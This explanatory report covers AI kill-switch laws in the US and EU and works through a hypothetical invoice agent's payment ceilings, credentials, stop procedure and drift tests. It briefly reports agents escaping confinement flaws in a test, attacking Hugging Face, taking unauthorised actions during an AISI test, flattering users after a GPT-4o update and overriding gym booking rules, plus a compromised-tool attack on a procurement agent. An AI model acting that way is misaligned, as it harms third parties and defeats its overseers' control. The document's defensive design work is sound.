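In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. By December 2, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by January 3, 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

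Its chances may improve after that. Democrats won both chambers in November and chose Lieu for their fourth-highest post in the House. Moran will co-chair a new AI safety caucus (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But President Trump, who in September called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", could veto a bill. For this reason, the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

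State laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union has already passed a law requiring a way to stop "high-risk" AI systems, though companies do not have to comply yet. Systems count as high-risk mainly because of what they are used for, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Stopping a system can itself leave a dangerous situation. The 737 MAX's cutout switches, for example, stopped MCAS but left the aircraft badly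 out of trim. The American bill mostly leaves this problem to later rules.

Organisations that use a high-risk system must suspend it when they have reason to think it poses a risk. Under Article 72, the company that supplies the system must also collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, which could reveal drift. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

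An agent that writes software or sorts email would usually fall outside the European law's high-risk category, however capable its model. The American bill has the opposite weakness, since it would cover a large commercial model whatever its use but not a small one that screens job applicants. Perez also criticizes the European law for not specifying who may order a suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may restart.

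Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the US, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to resume.

### Who has the authority to stop an agent

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He had two language models from different companies code about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, and kept 1,213 for analysis. He found no stop in roughly 80 percent of them. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the type of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear legal authority. With agents and physical systems, the technical means were usually missing.

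The coding relies on AI models and on public reports, which may omit unannounced shutdowns. If the pattern is right, a law requiring companies to build a shutdown capability would address the more common problem with agents. New legal powers would matter more for fraud and deepfakes, which the AI Kill Switch Act mostly would not cover.

Several parties can stop part of an agent's work. Suppose a small company builds a purchasing agent on a large developer's model, runs it on a rented server and gives it access to a customer's bank account. The developer can stop the model, the server's owner can turn off the machine, and the bank can block payments. H.R. 9917 would give the government power over the developer, but probably not over the others. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a way to stop the agent at each of these points, and emergency powers that cover the infrastructure agents run on.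 He would also give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence needed for the decision.

Giving more people the power to stop an agent also creates more ways to stop it by mistake or through fraud. Journalists used forged board documents to deceive the AI supervisor of a vending machine, and a forged government order could do much more damage. H.R. 9917 does not specify how a company should verify an order. The reported 90-minute deadline in June would have left Anthropic little time to check, so officials and companies would need to agree on a method in advance.

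*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who granted the permission had the authority to do so. The same gap affects a stop order sent directly to an agent, because a valid password does not prove that its holder has the legal right to shut down someone else's agent.

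Blycha and colleagues propose a public register that ties each agent to an identified person or company. Software would check each agent's legal authority as the agent acts, under rules cryptographically linked to its register entry. The design has not yet had a proper empirical test, and unregistered agents would remain a problem.

An agent may also have delegated work to other agents before anyone stops it. If the developer shuts down the model, every sub-agent that depends on the developer's servers stops too. But a sub-agent that runs on another company's model can continue, and so can an ordinary script that the agent has scheduled. Checks like those Blycha and colleagues propose could in principle stop the sub-agents as well, if each one's authority ended when the first agent's did. Every company whose systems the sub-agents use would have to run the check before accepting a command.

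Negligence law may already give companies a reason to build in an off switch. Blycha and colleagues argue that published accidents have made harm from AI agents foreseeable, so a responsible director could not approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. California made a related argument when it sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face breach. It claimed that the company had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

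## Designing limits, stops and monitoring for an AI agent

Suppose a wholesaler wants an AI agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent would compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and release payment if all three match. The wholesaler receives about 100 invoices a day, worth $150,000 in total. The company and its figures are hypothetical, but most of the controls come from published designs and official advice.

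Some of that advice would rule the project out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026; announced in CISA, 2026), which it wrote with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying out $150,000 a day is not low-risk, but the wholesaler can come closer to the advice by letting the agent pay only small, routine bills and by capping the total.

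### Ceilings on payments

The agent may release a payment alone only if

v(a) ≤ κ(s),

which is the refund shop's per-action limit with a ceiling that now depends on the situation s. Aldridge and Krawciw want a much lower ceiling for an agent that carries out actions itself than for one that drafts them for a person. The wholesaler sets three ceilings:

| Situation | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Established supplier, and the invoice matches an order and a delivery | $2,000 |
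| Established supplier, but no purchase order | $500 |
| New supplier, or bank details changed in the past 90 days | $0 |

A ceiling of $0 means a person approves every payment. The last row is there because fraudsters often pose as suppliers and ask for payment to a new account.

A payment gateway, a separate program that sends instructions to the bank, enforces the ceilings. It applies them regardless of the model's confidence, since a model can be confident about a forged invoice. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a more flexible boundary that requires more confidence for more serious actions. That could help with vaguely worded orders, but only under a fixed ceiling, because the confidence estimate may be wrong.

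The consequence v(a) can differ from the amount of the payment. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, but it redirects every later payment. If the wholesaler pays that supplier $40,000 a month, it should score the change at $40,000 or more. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest a severity scale for actions without a price, such as suspending an account.

A lower ceiling reduces the cost of one mistake but gives staff more to approve. Suppose 80 of the day's invoices fall within the ceilings and staff review the other 20, which takes an hour at three minutes each. If the wholesaler cut the $2,000 ceiling to $500 and staff had to approve 60 invoices, they would need three hours and might start approving without reading, as many users of coding agents do.

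The agent needs a limit on total payments as well as on each payment. The 80 payments total about $60,000 a day, or $7,500 an hour, so the wholesaler allows the agent to pay up to $15,000 in any rolling hour and $75,000 in any 24 hours. The agent also needs approval to pay any one supplier more than $4,000 a week.

Suppose a supplier's software then sends 100 old invoices again under new numbers, each for $1,900, and the agent fails to recognise them. Every payment passes the $2,000 test. If the agent pays nothing else that day, the losses depend on the other limits:

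| Limits in force | Duplicates paid in eight hours | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 per payment only | 100 | $190,000 |
| Also $15,000 an hour, with payments resuming as the hour rolls on | 56 | $106,400 |
| Also $75,000 a day | 39 | $74,100 |
| $2,000 per payment and $15,000 an hour, with a pause until someone reviews the breach | 7 | $13,300 |
| Also $4,000 a week per supplier | 2 | $3,800 |

Stopping the agent from acting alone after it breaches the aggregate ceiling, until someone reviews the breach, makes a large difference. Aldridge and Krawciw also recommend this pause. The drawback is that a busy month-end could trigger it too, so the finance director would have to raise the ceiling for those days in advance.

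### Credentials and approvals

The six agencies describe an agent much like the wholesaler's. In their scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent.

Narrower credentials would limit that attack. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents a design for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. The design assumes an attacker already controls the agent. The agent has its own identity and can act only through a gateway, while separate tool servers hold the passwords and keys.

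At the wholesaler, the agent could read invoices and submit payment requests, but only the gateway would hold the bank credential. An attacker who took over the agent could submit false requests, but the gateway would reject any that exceeded the ceilings. The gateway would also check the authority of any employee who asked the agent to pay something, so a junior clerk couldn't use the agent to exceed his limit.

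Podala Narasimha sorts an agent's tools into tiers by how much damage they can do, with the strictest rules for live systems. The wholesaler follows the tiers but relaxes one rule:

| Tier | Example at the wholesaler | Podala Narasimha's rule for live systems | The wholesaler's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read an invoice | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose | Draft a payment | Automatic, then human review | Automatic |
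| Act | Release a payment | Human approval | Automatic within the ceilings, otherwise human approval |
| Destructive | Delete a record or change bank details | Denied | Denied |

The wholesaler can justify the exception only if small payments are partly reversible, so its gateway holds every payment until 4 p.m. and then sends the day's payments to the bank together. Until then, staff can cancel a payment at no cost. Once the money has left, they depend on the supplier to return it.

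When a payment needs approval, the gateway ties the approval to the exact amount and account and sets a time for the approval to expire. The agent can't use a manager's approval of $3,200 for one supplier to pay a different supplier. The agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

### Raising the ceilings

The wholesaler should start with every ceiling at $0. For 20 working days, the agent drafts payments and people release them, which produces about 2,000 drafts to check. For a sample of these, staff should make their own decision before they see the agent's answer, because otherwise they may copy it.

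A good record should not automatically raise an agent's limits. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a proposal for financial firms, requires documented human approval for any increase, along with stress tests, a time limit and later recertification. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a maximum that only a new grant from the user can raise, regardless of the evidence about the agent. Below that maximum, an agent can lose authority at any time but needs evidence to gain more.

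An agent may be able to manufacture such evidence, so the wholesaler should use the gateway's records and not the agent's own reports. An agent also can't show that it handles a tool safely if it has never been allowed to use that tool. Letting the agent draft payments solves much of this problem, because it makes the same decisions without moving money.

An agent's authority can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, meelod describes assistants that gradually gain powers as someone adds a plugin, connects a database or automates the final click. If the wholesaler later lets the agent negotiate discounts by email, the wholesaler should treat that as a new grant of authority, even if the payment ceilings stay the same.

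### Stopping the agent

On August 20, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes its advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. This may require stopping the agent's process and cutting its access to the network and the underlying model.

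The wholesaler's procedure has five steps:

1. Block new actions. The gateway refuses all payment requests from the agent and holds the 4 p.m. batch.
2. Revoke credentials. Staff cancel the agent's identity and open sessions, then cut its access to the network and the model.
3. Stop sub-agents. Staff use a register to find every agent or scheduled script that the first agent started, and revoke their credentials too.
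4. Check payments in flight. Staff cancel or approve each payment in the queue and contact the bank about any that have left.
5. Hand the work to people, starting with invoices that are nearly overdue.

Staff disable the payment gateway first because it is the only route to the bank, so one command stops the losses while the slower work continues. If they began by shutting down the agent's process, payments already in the queue would still go out at 4 p.m. Any clerk in the accounts department should be able to give that command without proving that something is wrong, because an unnecessary stop delays payment by only a few hours on bills that are usually due in weeks.

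Because the agent has its own credentials, staff can cancel them and still make payments themselves. The 737 MAX's cutout switches lacked this separation, so pilots who used them to stop MCAS also lost their own electric trim.

If the stop comes at 2 p.m., the queue might hold 60 payments worth $45,000 in total. Staff can check those in an afternoon, but doing the agent's work by hand takes more people. At eight minutes per invoice, 100 invoices a day take more than 13 hours, or nearly two full-time clerks. If the wholesaler has moved its clerks to other jobs, it has no working fallback.

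Staffing also affects when the agent should run. The NCSC suggests starting with trials in office hours and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. With a rolling ceiling of $75,000 a day and no pause, an undetected fault could release $225,000 between Friday evening and Monday morning.

### Rehearsing a stop

Podala Narasimha recommends a single rehearsed action for disabling an agent, and the six agencies tell organisations to test their incident procedures. The wholesaler could first rehearse on a copy of its system, with invented suppliers and a test bank account. Someone would feed the agent duplicate invoices without telling the accounts department, then record when a clerk notices, when the gateway closes and when the last payment request arrives.

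The rehearsal should start while the agent has a sub-agent running and a payment scheduled for the next day, because a test on an idle agent would miss both. Staff should then try to use the revoked credentials. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions after circumstances have changed. If the gateway also stores old decisions, it might accept a credential that the wholesaler has revoked.

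Testers should also switch off one control at a time on the copy. If they disable the supplier cap, for instance, the hourly ceiling should still stop the duplicates at $13,300. The wholesaler should then rehearse once on the live system during a quiet hour, since the copy may have different permissions.

Outsiders can help detect a fault. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy to attribute. The wholesaler could label each payment notice as the agent's work and include a staffed phone number, so a supplier who is paid twice knows whom to call.

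### Changes in the model

The wholesaler rents its model from an AI company, which may replace it with a new version. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend recording the model's version for every decision. If errors rise on the day the version changes, staff will then have good reason to suspect the new version. Without this record, they might blame the suppliers.

Where the vendor allows it, the wholesaler should stay on one version until a new one passes a set of test tasks. The set might contain 200 old invoices with known correct answers, including 40 traps such as duplicates, altered totals and hidden instructions to the agent. Staff should run the tests on every new version, and on a schedule in case the vendor changes something without notice.

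Passing all 40 traps would be weaker evidence than it sounds. The probability that an agent passes every one, if it misses a share m of such traps, is

(1 − m)⁴⁰.

An agent that falls for 7 percent of traps (m = 0.07) would still get a perfect score about one time in 18. With 300 traps, the same agent would almost certainly fail at least one. The traps also need regular rewording, because the six agencies warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of agent tests.

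A tested update can still go wrong, as happened in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. An update that OpenAI released on April 25 made the model excessively agreeable, so that it flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. By the company's account, its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

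An overly agreeable model could also cost the wholesaler money by giving in to a supplier who insists that a disputed bill is correct. Testing the model only on invoices would not reveal this, so the test set should also include arguments with suppliers.

Staff can detect other problems by tracking how often the agent takes each action. Suppose it normally pays 70 percent of invoices, sends 20 percent to a person and queries 10 percent with the supplier. If queries fall to 3 percent after an update, the invoices may have improved, or the agent may have stopped checking delivery records. A clerk can find out which by rechecking 50 recent payments.

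An overall rate can stay the same while the rates for individual groups change. Aldridge and Krawciw simulated a fraud model that began to treat one group of customers differently after retraining. The model still declined 12.5 percent of all payments, but the share of honest customers it wrongly declined rose from 11 to 25 percent in that group and fell to 5 percent among everyone else. The wholesaler should therefore compare the agent's actions across types of supplier, such as small and large ones.

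If a check fails, the wholesaler can reduce the agent's authority without shutting it down. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that loses the right to act alone but can still analyse and recommend. The invoice agent would go back to drafting payments, which would still save staff most of the time it saves them now.

The wholesaler can also return to the old model if the vendor still offers it. It has to restore that version's instructions and tools too, because a partial rollback can create a new fault, as it did at Knight. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of an Australian government standard, calls for kill switches and rollback that restore the "last known safe state".

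### Commercial kill switches

Security companies now sell ways to stop agents. In late 2026, CrowdStrike added an "AI Kill Switch" to its product for monitoring agents inside a company. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, an administrator can use it to halt an agent, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines and cut it off from the company's network. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that the tool is available immediately. TechRadar adds that the tool will stop agents at a gateway first and on individual machines "soon".

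How well such a switch works depends on where the agent runs. It could probably stop an invoice agent on the wholesaler's own server. If the agent ran in an accounting company's cloud service and had its own bank credential, cutting it off from the wholesaler's network might not stop any payments. The switch also can't stop payments already at the bank or work the agent has passed to another company's agent.

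Other products work through the agent's permissions. TechRadar reports that Straiker's product can revoke access to particular tools and data, which would suit a cloud agent better. Trust3 AI's product can stop an agent automatically when its security score falls below a threshold. This saves time spent deciding whether to intervene, but the score has to be reliable because a wrong one would halt legitimate work.

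Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". He has a commercial interest in detection, but several earlier cases support his point. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had finished their attack before OpenAI knew they were responsible.

Neither article gives figures for how quickly CrowdStrike's switch works, how often it fails or how well it finds sub-agents. Before buying such a switch, the wholesaler should ask to rehearse with it and count the payment requests that arrive after someone triggers it.

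### Where the comparison with trading fails

The ceilings, the paused gateway and the count of pending payments all have close equivalents in securities trading. These controls work well there because a trading program only buys, sells or cancels, and multiplying price by quantity gives the size of an order. meelod points out that an agent may write code, search documents and contact people, and that no single equivalent of a position limit covers all of these.

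A spending limit can miss harms that involve little money. In August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the user had not approved this and that the agent could not reverse it. The place in the class was worth perhaps $20, so a spending limit would not have stopped the agent. After the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that a person review and approve agents' actions.

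The invoice agent has the same problem with email. It could write to a supplier and accept responsibility for damaged goods worth $80,000. The message costs nothing to send, but it could weaken the wholesaler's position in a dispute. Aldridge and Krawciw discuss a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot.

The wholesaler can limit the agent to certain kinds of action instead of pricing each one. If the agent can send only five standard messages, such as a request for a missing order number, it can't admit liability, and staff can count its messages as a broker counts orders. This makes the agent less useful, since a supplier with an unusual question has to wait for a person. That seems worth accepting for an agent that handles money, but a similar restriction on a research assistant that mostly reads and writes would remove the reason for having it.

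meelod raises two further differences. An agent's mistakes can be hard to recognise, because it may use each tool correctly while pursuing the wrong goal and give a plausible explanation. Its behaviour can also change with a new model or data source, so an approval may soon be out of date. Harm from a biased hiring tool or a misleading medical summary may build up slowly, with no price to trigger a circuit breaker.

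Unlike Knight's router, which could not look for a way around a limit, the agents in OpenAI's July test found flaws in the software that confined them. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in their controls, and recommends several layers of isolation. The wholesaler should therefore keep its gateway on a separate system that the agent can't modify, and should not give an invoice agent tools for running code.

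### Evidence that the controls work

The wholesaler can test its limits by submitting a payment of $2,001, or eight payments of $1,900 in an hour, and seeing whether the gateway refuses. A refusal is good evidence that the limits work as written, but not that $2,000 is the right amount or that an agent could never get around the gateway.

There is much less evidence that the whole design reduces harm in practice. Podala Narasimha analyses which layer should stop which attack but reports no measured results. He proposes experiments that would add the layers one at a time, count successful attacks and measure how many approvals people have to handle. Aldridge and Krawciw tested their methods for detecting drift on synthetic data. The six agencies say that gaps in current evaluations make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably.

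On July 28, 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. Agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The team's emergency stop contained the incident within about an hour of discovery, which is fast compared with many of the earlier cases. But by the time the team discovered the incident, the agents had already taken the 19 actions that AISI later counted.

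The wholesaler can collect its own evidence by checking every payment the gateway blocks. If 45 of 50 blocked payments turn out to be honest bills, the ceilings mostly cause delay, and the finance director may want to raise them. But if the other five were duplicates of $1,900 each, the ceilings also saved $9,500. Staff should also check a random sample of the payments that went through, because they can't find what the limits miss by checking only blocked payments.
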